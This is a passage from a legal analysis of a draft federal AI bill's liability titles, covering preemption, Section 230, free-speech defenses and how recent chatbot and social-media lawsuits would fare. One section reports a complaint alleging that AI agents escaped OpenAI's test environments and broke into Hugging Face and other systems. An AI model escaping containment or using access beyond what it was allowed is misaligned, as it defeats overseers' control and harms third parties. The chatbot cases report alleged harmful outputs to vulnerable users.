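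If a state gave developers immunity for following an industry standard, that immunity could defeat claims under the state's own law but not a claim under Title VII.

| State law | Does section 1701 protect it? | Does it conflict with Title VII? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Yes, as common law | Rarely | Survives |
| A consumer-protection law for all businesses | Yes | Rarely | Survives |
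| Liability without a defect, for AI developers only | Probably not | Arguably | Probably survives |
| Immunity for AI developers | Probably not | Yes, if it blocks a federal claim | Applies to state claims only |

Title I has no preemption clause of its own, so the chatbot laws in New York and California would also remain in force unless a company could not obey both the state and federal rules. If the FTC required a break reminder every hour and California required one every three hours, an hourly reminder would satisfy both.

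### The "one rulebook" promise

The draft would add a federal liability claim but leave most state liability law in place. Companies would face the same minimum standard in every state, but they would still have to follow each state's own law. When her office released the draft, Senator Marsha Blackburn called for "one federal rulebook" to solve the "patchwork of state laws", but on liability the draft would do almost the opposite.

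Law firms describe the bill's effect on state law differently. Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) lists "preempting state law" among the bill's broad implications, but later explains that the bill spares generally applicable law and advises companies to assume that state AI laws remain enforceable. Barnes & Thornburg expects many state laws on bias audits and transparency to survive. A highlight in the firm's alert suggests that states could always enact greater protections, but the body correctly attributes that permission to Titles IV and V.

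Baker Donelson's *Emerging Federal AI Policy* also predicts that state statutes on AI will probably survive because the draft preserves generally applicable law. The prediction is reasonable, but a better reason for it is that most of these statutes would not conflict with the draft. Baker Donelson adds that Title VI displaces state laws on catastrophic risks from the most powerful models, but the March text of Title VI has no preemption clause. The December summary from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office did promise to displace those laws, as Loring (2026) accurately reported in January in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*.

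To create a single set of liability rules, Congress would have to rewrite section 734 to displace state liability law whether or not that law conflicts, and remove common law from section 1701. Injured people would then depend entirely on Title VII, despite its gaps.

### Eighteen months with Section 230 still in force

Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. It applies to most federal civil claims as well as state ones. The draft repeals it, but only two years after enactment, while both liability titles take effect after 180 days. If the president signed the draft on 1 July 2027, the dates would be:

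| When the harm happens | Title VII | Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 28 December 2027 | Not yet in effect | In force |
| 28 December 2027 to 30 June 2029 | In effect | In force |
| From 1 July 2029 | In effect | Repealed |

For about eighteen months, people could sue under Title VII while developers could still invoke Section 230. The draft does not specify which prevails. The developer has the better argument, because courts try to give effect to both statutes where they can, and a Congress that postponed Section 230's repeal for two years presumably wanted the protection to last that long. A claimant could respond that a new statute about AI should override an older, general one.

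Waiting for the repeal of Section 230 probably wouldn't help a claimant. Title VII gives claimants four years to sue, so someone hurt in 2028 could file in August 2029, after the repeal had taken effect. But the developer would argue that the old law still governs what it did in 2028. In *Hughes Aircraft v. Schumer* (1997), the Supreme Court refused to apply a statute that eliminated a defense to a case about earlier conduct. The draft does not make the repeal retroactive, so the same presumption against retroactivity would protect the developer.

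The version in the December summary would have kept Section 230 and added a "Bad Samaritan" exception for platforms that purposefully facilitate or solicit content that violates federal criminal law. Loring expected platforms to lose many of their quick dismissals even under that change, because courts would have to examine what a platform had facilitated. The draft goes much further by repealing Section 230 entirely, and Manatt expects significant litigation from combining repeal with a private right to sue. Repeal could also happen without the rest of the draft, since Proskauer notes that Blackburn co-sponsors a separate Senate bill, S.3546, that would also repeal Section 230.

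Repealing Section 230 would remove a defense, but the claimant would still have to prove one of the four grounds in Title VII or a claim under some other law.

### Whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's own words

Courts have not settled whether Section 230 protects what a chatbot writes. The statute covers only information from "another" provider, and it defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. A developer that is even partly responsible for a chatbot's words is therefore not protected for them.

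A developer could argue that it only supplies a neutral tool, because the user writes the prompt and the model answers it using patterns in training data written by millions of other people. Courts have protected search engines that display short extracts from other people's websites, and a chatbot's answer might look like a longer extract.

The comparison is weak when the chatbot composes something new. The app told the father to give his three-year-old an adult dose, which no website had told him to do. During a 2023 Supreme Court argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI that generates poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting other people's content and is not protected. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have also said that it doesn't cover generative AI. A judge's remark during argument and a legislator's later opinion don't bind courts, but the text of Section 230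 supports this reading.

The draft's definition of a chatbot would also help claimants. It covers a service that produces "new expressive content or responses", so any company subject to the chatbot duty runs software that does more than pass on other people's words.

The developer has a better defense if its chatbot searches the web and repeats, word for word, a forum post explaining how to hide an eating disorder. Section 230 may well protect the developer in that case because someone else provided the information. If the chatbot rewrites the post as a friendly ten-day plan, much of the harmful content is the chatbot's own. A court would have to decide how much rewriting is enough to remove the protection, perhaps by asking whether the changes contributed to what made the content harmful.

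Repeal would therefore matter less for ChatGPT than for AI systems that choose what people see. Title VII covers any AI system, including the software that recommends videos on a social network. If that software keeps showing a girl other users' videos about starving themselves, the company would argue that Section 230 protects it because the users provided the videos. Federal appeals courts disagree about this argument. In 2024 the Third Circuit held that TikTok's recommendations were TikTok's own expression and so fell outside Section 230. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Facebook from a claim over the way its algorithm promoted racist content.

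Even during the eighteen months, a claimant could avoid much of the Section 230 problem by bringing a claim that does not depend on what another person posted. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents bring such a claim over a Snapchat filter that showed how fast users were traveling and allegedly encouraged their sons to speed. A claim that a chatbot failed to alert a parent would be similar.

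Claims over broken promises are also fairly safe from Section 230. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit dismissed users' product-liability claims against an anonymous messaging app under Section 230, but let them sue over its promise to unmask bullies, which it allegedly never kept. A father who relied on ChatGPT's parental alerts could make much the same argument under Title VII's express-warranty ground.

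### The objection that the draft regulates speech

Without Section 230, developers could still raise the First Amendment as a defense. It applies even when one private person sues another, because a court's award of damages is an act of government. In 2011, for example, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment barred a father from recovering damages from a church that had picketed his son's military funeral.

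A chatbot developer would argue that a duty to prevent harm from words would force it to censor them. If a company may have to pay damages whenever a sentence contributes to someone's distress, it will train its chatbot to avoid illness, religion, sex and death. Users who wanted to discuss those subjects would be unable to, although most would have come to no harm.

The usual reply to the free speech objection is that the law regulates how a company builds a product, as it does for physical products such as coffee pots. Title VII's definition of design covers training, testing and the choice of data, none of which is a message. On this view, the claimant objects to the process that produced a dangerous machine, and the machine's words are only evidence that the process was careless.

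Courts first have to decide whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, in a Florida case over a teenager's death, Judge Anne Conway declined to hold that it did and let product claims against Character.AI proceed. Her ruling helps claimants, but it is a trial judge's preliminary decision. She also accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. That right may matter more than any right of the developer's, because a reader can have an interest in words that no human wrote.

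The draft's phrase "new expressive content" helps claimants under Section 230, but it also makes the developer's First Amendment argument easier, because it reads like an admission that chatbots produce expression. A developer might call the output somebody else's information under Section 230 and its own protected expression under the First Amendment. Lawyers may plead alternative defenses, but a judge would notice the tension between these two.

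The AI LEAD Act tried to answer the free speech objection in its findings, which state that it sets rules for products liability "without implicating expressive speech". Title VII omits that finding. The loss is modest, because judges would have decided the constitutional question for themselves anyway, but the finding would have given them a reason to read "design" narrowly, as covering a product's features and not its messages. Title VII also lacks the platform duty's ban on enforcement based on viewpoint, as does the chatbot duty.

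### When the safer design is a different message

The design argument works well for some claims and badly for others, depending largely on what the claimant thinks the developer should have built. Courts apply strict scrutiny, their toughest test, to most laws that single out speech for its content. Under that test, the government must have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Rules that do not depend on content usually face an easier test.

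| What the claimant says was missing | Does it depend on what the chatbot writes? | Free-speech risk |
|---|---|---|
| A break reminder after three hours | No | Low |
| A parental alert that the company had promised | Only to detect a crisis | Low |
| A warning that safeguards weaken in long conversations | No, but the company must publish a statement | Fairly low if the warning is factual |
| A check on drug doses | Yes, for factual accuracy | Moderate |
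| Training not to affirm delusions | Yes | High |
| Training not to discuss suicide in fiction | Yes | Very high |

Dana's claim over the messages in radio static is difficult because her reasonable alternative design is a chatbot that says something different. The developer would say she wants a court to punish it for agreeing with a user. Dana would answer that her claim concerns carelessness toward a person in an obvious crisis, and that she must prove an actual injury.

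Recent rulings on social media laws suggest that neither side can win just by calling something "design" or "speech". In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit declined to issue a blanket injunction against a California law's limits on personalized feeds for minors, because whether an algorithm is expressive depends on how it works. But it blocked the law's rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default. The court treated that rule as a restriction on content, even though a like counter looks like an ordinary design feature.

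Private lawsuits over platform design have made more progress. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their platforms had harmed her as a child. The judge had let the case go to trial over features such as infinite scrolling, but not over what other users had posted. Similar features in a companion app, such as messages begging a user to come back, would be a promising basis for a claim under either liability title. But because those messages are speech, a developer would still raise a First Amendment defense.

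Laws that require companies to protect people from particular messages are at greater risk of being struck down. A Mississippi law requires social networks to make reasonable efforts to keep minors away from material that promotes self-harm, eating disorders and other dangers. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let the law remain in force during a lawsuit. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed but wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. The platform duty in section 412 lists similar harms but covers only design features. The chatbot duty doesn't list specific harms and isn't limited to design features.

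The Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) may be even more useful to developers. Colorado had banned licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and defended the ban as a regulation of medical treatment. The Court held that the ban regulated speech based on viewpoint when applied to a counselor who only talks to clients. A developer challenging an FTC rule against affirming certain beliefs would compare the rule to Colorado's ban. The comparison is fairly strong if the rule covers a disputed subject such as gender transition. It is weaker for a lawsuit like Dana's, because that kind of suit requires proof that careless conduct injured a particular person, while Colorado could discipline a counselor without showing that anyone had been hurt.

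The First Amendment protects encouraging suicide to some extent, though less than it protects most opinions. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court, reviewing the conviction of a former nurse who had urged strangers online to kill themselves, struck down the state's ban on encouraging suicide but upheld its ban on assisting it. A claim would therefore more easily survive a First Amendment defense if the chatbot gave a suicidal user instructions than if it merely agreed that life is hopeless.

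The closest precedent for factual mistakes is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* when deciding what was safe to eat, became critically ill and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that they could not sue the publisher, partly because products liability did not extend to the ideas in a book. That holding may not bar a claim by the girl with liver failure, because the court distinguished books from technical tools such as aeronautical charts, and suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might also be a product. An app that calculates a child's dose is much more like a chart than an encyclopedia. A general chatbot answering the same question is harder to classify, since people use it for both facts and conversation.

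The aim of protecting children does not remove the free-speech problem. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check users' ages, and applied a test that is easier to satisfy than strict scrutiny. The ruling gives the two liability titles only limited support because it concerned sexual material that minors have no right to see, while a 15-year-old has a right to read most of what a chatbot might write about history, politics or grief.

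Developers could also attack the chatbot duty as too vague. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit narrowed an injunction against California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, but kept it in place for provisions that depended on whether a practice was "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being. It found that such terms did not make clear enough to companies what the law prohibited. Title I's undefined "harms" are at least as vague. The FTC would reply that courts have been applying "reasonable care" for centuries. That is a good answer for physical injuries, but less convincing for a user's changed opinions or hurt feelings. Specific safeguards from the FTC would reduce the vagueness, but the more precisely they dictated a chatbot's replies, the more they would look like regulation of speech.

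## How recent cases would fare under the draft

Courts are already dealing with many of these arguments under existing law, in lawsuits over chatbots, social media and AI agents. The draft would not cover the events behind those lawsuits because it is not retroactive. But the facts are a good test of its wording, so this section applies both liability titles as if they had been in force at the time.

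### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI. One chatbot allegedly used sexually suggestive language and asked whether he had a plan for suicide, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google in federal court that October. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices.

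Character.AI asked the judge to dismiss the case. Slides from George Mason University (2026) reproduce its main arguments. The company compared the case to failed lawsuits over music, films and video games, and argued that the First Amendment barred it. It also argued that product-liability law does not cover a service or "intangible content and ideas".

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app itself, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not where they concerned ideas the chatbots expressed. She left open whether the chatbots' output was speech. The title of the article *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* therefore overstates the ruling.

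Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four others. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. No jury heard the evidence, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

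The draft's Title VII treats every AI system as a product, so Garcia would not have had to prove that Character.AI's app was one. Character.AI would still have distinguished the app from the ideas it expressed, but as part of a First Amendment defense. Garcia's safest claim would have been that the app lacked an age check, because that claim does not depend on what the chatbots wrote.

The draft would also have increased the founders' risk of personal liability. Title VII defines a developer as any person, including an individual, who "designs" or "codes" an AI system for others to use. Under a literal reading, each founder would be strictly liable for a defective system, as would a junior engineer who wrote part of it. Existing law holds people responsible for their own carelessness at work, but strict product liability normally falls on the business that sells the product. A court would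 probably look for a way to spare the engineer, though the definition has no exception for employees.

Google's position is less clear. Conway let Garcia proceed against Google partly as a component supplier, but Title VII has no rule for component suppliers. Garcia would have had to prove that Google was itself a developer, for instance by showing that it had designed part of the underlying model.

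Under Title I, the FTC or Florida could have sued Character.AI over the same facts. Sewell had already been struggling with his mental health, but they would have had to show only that the chatbot was a contributing factor, so causation would have been easier for them to prove than for Garcia. But Garcia would have received money only if a government won it for her. Neither title would have stopped the defendants from settling, so the speech question might still have remained open.

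### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. They also alleged that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

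If the Raines could prove that last allegation, they would have much of what they need to show a reasonable alternative design under Title VII. OpenAI could hardly call the safeguard infeasible if it was already using it before Adam's death. OpenAI might answer that refusing to reproduce a novel is very different from cutting off a suicidal teenager, who could be in more danger with nobody to talk to. That is a serious objection to ending the conversation, but it is weaker against a design in which the chatbot keeps talking and refuses to help with a suicide plan.

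OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for several years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). These referrals are evidence of care, but the Raines could also use them to show that the danger was foreseeable and that ChatGPT had many chances to respond more effectively.

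The older history is a bigger problem for the Raines. California's older cases generally treat a suicide as breaking the chain of causation, unless the defendant's carelessness produced an uncontrollable impulse in the person. Title VII requires proximate cause but doesn't specify whether a suicide breaks the chain, so federal judges would have to decide. Under Title I, the FTC could probably avoid most of this dispute.

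*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that OpenAI also blamed Adam's misuse of ChatGPT. That defense would not defeat a strict-liability claim under Title VII, which covers foreseeable misuse. But OpenAI could make a more unusual argument under Title VII, that Adam was a deployer partly at fault for his own death and his parents' award should be reduced. Under the title, every user is a deployer, a deployer who intentionally misuses a system can be liable for the harm, and section 732(c) refers to the "portion" that each person caused. A judge might well refuse to apply a rule for businesses to a child in crisis, but the text does not rule out this argument.

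#### Twelve cases before one judge

By early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the merits of *Raine*. After a January hearing, the Superior Court of California (2026) grouped it with suits from San Diego, Los Angeles and Alameda counties. National Law Review counts twelve coordinated cases. They all concern GPT-4o, according to Tech Justice Law's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*, and will go through pretrial proceedings together in San Francisco.

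OpenAI has described ChatGPT in those proceedings as a "software based service". If the court agrees that it is not a product, the Raines could lose their strict-liability claim but still reach a jury on negligence. In California's coordinated social-media cases, the judge ruled that the platforms were not products but let the plaintiffs continue with negligence claims, and one of them later won at trial. National Law Review therefore goes too far in expecting such a ruling to decide the litigation. Title VII would let the Raines keep both claims.

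#### Victims who never used the chatbot

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. A state lawsuit focuses on her death and a federal one on his. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg denied OpenAI's request to pause the federal case until the state one was resolved, finding "substantial doubt" that the state proceedings would resolve everything, according to the Daily Journal (2026). Title I would cover only Soelberg's death, because his mother was not the user. Both estates could sue under Title VII in the same federal court.

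A widow's lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is a harder case. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow has replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

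Title VII would weaken the argument about duty, because section 711 makes a developer liable to anyone its careless design harms. But the title's warning claim concerns instructions and warnings about the product, and does not obviously require a call to the police. The widow would have to present the missing alert as a design flaw and persuade a jury that the flaw was a proximate cause of a murder someone else chose to commit. Title I would not help her, because her husband was not the user either.

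#### The states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general announced separate lawsuits against OpenAI, following one by Florida in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The alleged harms include suicide, violence, delusions, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. Private plaintiffs filed five more cases the same week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

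The draft would preserve the states' own consumer-protection claims and let states bring additional ones. A false promise of safety could support an express-warranty claim under Title VII, but only in federal court. A state could bring a Title I claim in its own courts, but the FTC could then move the case to federal court. An attorney general who wanted a local jury might therefore leave Title I out of the complaint.

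### The social-media verdicts in California and New Mexico

Blackburn wrote in April that "landmark social media verdicts in California and New Mexico" had created momentum for holding technology companies accountable. But both juries applied existing law, which weakens her complaint that these companies alone escape a duty of care.

In the California case, a young woman known as Kaley said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently and failed to warn users of the dangers. The jury ordered Meta to pay $4.2 million and Google to pay $1.8 million, according to KSL's *Meta asks California judge to throw out landmark social media addiction verdict*. Half of the $6 million total was punitive damages.

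Judge Carolyn Kuhl upheld the verdict in June, ruling that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred claims about addictive design features, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge upholds $6M social media addiction verdict against Meta, YouTube* (2026). Meta and YouTube have appealed, according to Fortune (2026). Google argued on the day of the verdict that YouTube is a streaming platform and not a social-media site, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026).

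The state itself brought the New Mexico case. A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury found that Meta had misled people about the safety of its two main apps and had put young users at risk of sexual exploitation and mental-health harm. The jury ordered the company to pay $375 million, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026). Moon's *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico* (2026) reports that in August a judge found that Meta was a public nuisance and ordered it to pay that amount toward state programs, bringing the total to $942 million. It is unclear whether Meta has appealed.

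Readers may confuse this case with a much larger award in the same state. The Associated Press's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) describes that award, an October order about privacy and content moderation on Facebook, issued six months after Blackburn's article.

#### An AI system inside an app

Title I would not have affected either case, because a video feed is not a chatbot. The platform duty in section 412 fits the facts much better, but it is outside the two liability titles.

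Title VII would apply only to the platforms' AI systems. The software that chooses the next video probably qualifies, but an endless page does not, since scrolling involves no prediction or decision. Kaley might argue that the whole app is the product because, under section 702, an AI system "may be integrated into" other software. But that clause only confirms that AI inside an app still counts as AI. It does not obviously make the rest of the app an AI system. She would have to show that the recommendations, and not just the scrolling, were a proximate cause of her depression. The Los Angeles jury, by contrast, was able to consider the design features together.

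Kaley would also have to prove a reasonable alternative design for a claim of careless design, and she might lose the $3 million in punitive damages, which Title VII does not mention. The jury made Meta pay 70 percent of the award and Google 30 percent. That division would be difficult under Title VII, because its rule on joint fault covers a developer and a deployer, not two developers of separate products. She would do better with her California negligence claim, which the draft preserves.

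New Mexico would have even less reason to use Title VII. It could seek damages on behalf of individual children, but only the U.S. attorney general could seek civil penalties, and Title VII has no equivalent of public nuisance. However, section 731(5) lets a state attorney general obtain any other relief that "the Attorney General or State attorney general may consider to be appropriate". Read literally, this would let New Mexico's attorney general decide that $567 million for state programs was appropriate, without the judge's approval. The wording is presumably a drafting error, because the matching clause in Title I leaves the decision to the court, and judges are unlikely to give up that power.

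Meta's settlement with other states may be a better guide than either verdict to what a large chatbot company could face under existing law. Four states took Meta to trial in Oakland in August 2026 over harm to children, and the company settled less than ten days later (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). It agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories up to $17.1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Texas announced a separate settlement of more than $1 billion. The main agreement would also generally limit teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and restrict access between midnight and 6 a.m. Title I contains no rule as specific as either limit.

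### AI models that entered other organizations' systems

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents escaped their supposedly protected environments at OpenAI, reached the internet and broke into another company's platform. OpenAI has publicly acknowledged the incident, in which the victim was Hugging Face. The complaint also alleges that agents tried to enter a University of New Mexico digital library and gained access to an Australian government health database.

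Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits filed the complaint in San Francisco in November against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX companies. They seek an injunction but not damages. California law requires private plaintiffs in such cases to have lost money or property, but the state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organization can meet this test by diverting staff time to deal with the unlawful conduct. Bernard and Hendrix note that Iowa's October lawsuit against OpenAI has a separate count on testing autonomous agents.

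Existing law offers little help to a company seeking compensation for such a break-in. The federal computer-crime statute lets hacking victims sue, but it mostly covers intentional access and expressly excludes claims for negligent software design. State negligence law often does not compensate purely financial losses. Title VII appears to fill this gap because it covers financial injury and includes testing in its definition of design, but several of its other provisions would hinder such a claim.

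#### Who was harmed and who could sue

Neither the FTC nor a state would have a good claim under Title I, because it covers only harm to a chatbot's users. Hugging Face was not using the escaped agents, and a model still in testing has no users outside the lab. The chatbot duty applies to "development", so a developer must take care before release, but the harm must still be to a user.

Hugging Face probably could not sue under Title VII either, because section 731 lists individuals and attorneys general but not companies. The nonprofits have the same problem, including the Alliance for Secure AI, which is one of the draft's announced supporters.

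If an agent exposed someone's private records, that person could sue. Section 731 does not require the claimant to be American, so an Australian patient might sue too, though a court could doubt that Congress meant to compensate people for harm abroad. Proving harm may also be difficult. Title VII counts emotional distress as harm, but federal courts require a concrete injury, and they may not find one if an agent opened a record but nobody misused it. An attorney general could seek damages for many such people together. The company would still have to pay to investigate the break-in and rebuild the systems.

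#### A model that nobody has sold

A strict-liability claim would almost certainly fail if the lab had neither sold nor distributed the model. That could change if the lab was testing a version that customers were already using.

A claim of careless design is more promising. Section 711(a)(1) does not mention a sale, and careless testing counts as careless design. The claimant must prove a reasonable alternative design as of "the time of sale or distribution", and OpenAI would argue that this is impossible without a sale. The claimant would answer that those words set the date for comparing designs and do not limit who can sue.

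She could also argue that the requirement doesn't apply because her complaint is about how the lab ran the test, not about the model's design. That argument would probably fail in an ordinary product case, but it fits the facts here fairly well, since better isolation might have prevented the break-in without any change to the model. A court could accept it, though the drafters were clearly thinking of products that had reached the public.

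The remaining grounds for liability add little. A warning would have been useless because nobody outside the lab was operating the agents. OpenAI was also a deployer, since it was using its own system, but nothing in the complaint's account of July suggests that it intentionally misused the agents.

The table shows the likely result in each case, with a question mark where the answer is doubtful.

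| Case | Present law | Title I | Title VII |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | Settled after most claims survived dismissal | The FTC or Florida could sue; no claim for the mother | App counts as a product; claim over the missing age check probably reaches a jury; claims over the chatbots' words (?) |
| *Raine* | Pending; negligence claim probably reaches a jury (?); strict liability (?) | The FTC or California could sue; no claim for the parents | ChatGPT counts as a product; proximate cause (?) |
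| Social-media verdicts | Plaintiffs won $6 million in California, now on appeal, and $942 million in New Mexico | Does not apply | Covers recommendation software but probably not scrolling (?) |
| Testing incidents | Injunction suit pending; damages for hacked companies (?) | No claim, because no user was harmed | Companies probably cannot sue (?); individuals could allege careless testing (?); strict liability fails if the model was unreleased |

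## The case for and against these liability rules

Almost everybody in this debate accepts that a company should pay when its carelessness hurts somebody. They disagree about whether a new federal right to sue would improve AI safety enough to justify its drawbacks, and whether Congress should instead rely on existing law or safety regulators.

### Making developers pay for harm they can prevent

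When Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025, Durbin argued that letting victims sue would force companies to build AI with safety in mind. Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car. If the car injures a child, the parents can sue its maker. The comparison depends on who can prevent the injury. Parents cannot inspect a chatbot's training, but its developer can test it on thousands of conversations before release and can usually fix a fault for every user at once.

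Lawsuits also leave the choice of precaution to the company. A regulator that wanted to protect suicidal users would have to choose in advance among hotline messages, alerts to parents and limits on long conversations, and its choice might be out of date within a year. A developer that has to pay for injuries has a reason to find out which of these works and to try measures nobody in government has thought of. Weil, the law professor who would treat the most powerful models like dynamite, and his coauthor Arnold argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) that liability can reduce risk cheaply without discouraging innovation, especially under uncertainty.

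Donna Rice Hughes, who runs the online child-safety group Enough Is Enough, said that protecting children, winning the AI race and letting people sue developers are "not mutually exclusive goals". Her statement is one of 23 from supporters in *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), published by the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, and the only one that mentions lawsuits. John Iannarelli, a former FBI agent, praises the duty of care, and the film-industry group CreativeFuture wants companies held responsible for foreseeable harm. Many of the other supporters are interested mainly in copyright, so the draft's long list of supporters is weak evidence of support for its liability titles.

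### Punishing developers and slowing AI

Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, considers the draft a "regulate-first" plan and prefers President Trump's "try-first" approach. The article itself warns that the draft's "punitive liability regime" would dramatically hinder AI development.

Thierer argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that governments should let people try new technologies and deal with most harms afterwards, partly through ordinary tort law. Someone who holds this view can accept the Raines' lawsuit against OpenAI and still ask why AI cases need a separate, broader right to sue.

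Title VII doesn't cap damages, covers a broad list of harms and doesn't define "defective", which makes it hard for a company to estimate what it might owe. A company worried about this might withdraw features that help many people and occasionally hurt someone, such as answers to medical questions.

Lanphear objects to the timing. She thinks the AI LEAD Act's findings of harm probably allude to the chatbot lawsuits, in which no court had yet held a developer liable. Blackburn's draft leaves the findings out, but the objection still has some force because *Garcia* settled and no jury has decided *Raine*. Supporters could answer that settlements are part of the problem because a rich company can keep settling to avoid a ruling.

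### Safety rules, audits and safe harbors

Others want new rules for AI but would rather tell companies in advance what to do than let juries decide years later. Companies that followed the rules might get a safe harbor from some or all lawsuits.

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act, which would protect AI developers from lawsuits over errors that occur when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems for clients. In return, developers would have to publish documents explaining how their systems work and where they fail. If X-ray software missed a tumor, Title VII would let the patient sue the developer, while under the RISE Act the patient would usually have to sue the hospital or the radiologist.

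In 2025, Dean Ball, who later advised the White House on AI, proposed a broader bargain in which developers could volunteer for supervision by government-licensed private bodies in exchange for protection from lawsuits over their users' misuse. A supervisor that ignored violations could lose its license, and its clients would then lose their protection.

A safe harbor gives companies certainty, but it can protect them even when the approved safeguards fail. Michigan adopted one for medicines in the 1990s, barring most lawsuits over drugs that federal regulators had approved. The painkiller Vioxx later turned out to increase the risk of heart attacks. Its maker, Merck, agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims, but Michigan's law kept most of the state's residents from sharing in the money. Michigan repealed the law in 2023.

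A weaker version might work better. Courts could presume that a company that passed an audit took reasonable care, and let the victim prove otherwise. Title VII gives companies less protection than that, because it treats compliance with a safety rule as only one piece of evidence.

### Whether courts can judge an AI design

There is little evidence yet on how well courts judge AI, but they have long judged technical decisions in medicine. In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (2006), by David Studdert and colleagues, physicians reviewed 1,452 closed claims and decided whether a medical error had injured the patient. Patients received money in 73 percent of the claims that involved an error and in 28 percent of those that did not.

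That is a fairly good record, though most of the claims settled, so it reflects the whole system more than juries alone. But legal fees and other administrative costs came to 54 cents for every dollar of compensation, and the average claim took five years from injury to resolution.

AI developers would be harder to judge than doctors, who have established standards of practice. Developers are still working theirs out, so expert witnesses would have more to disagree about. But the evidence could be better, because an expert can rerun a chatbot's conversations, as Dana's did, but not an operation.

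The delay is a more serious problem. If an AI case also took five years, the verdict would concern a model that its developer had replaced many times. Damages would still help the victim, but the ruling would be a poor guide to designing the next model. Courts therefore seem better suited to compensating people than to setting technical standards, which is a reason to combine lawsuits with agency rules.

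### Liability and innovation in other industries

Jaw implants provide some of the best evidence for the critics. In the 1980s a small Texas company called Vitek made implants containing a few cents' worth of Teflon, which it bought from DuPont. The implants broke down inside patients' jaws, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars defending itself. DuPont and other suppliers then stopped selling materials to many makers of permanent implants.

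In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices before and after the lawsuits. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others. The suppliers' own polymer patenting did not change significantly, so the harm was to the companies that depended on those suppliers.

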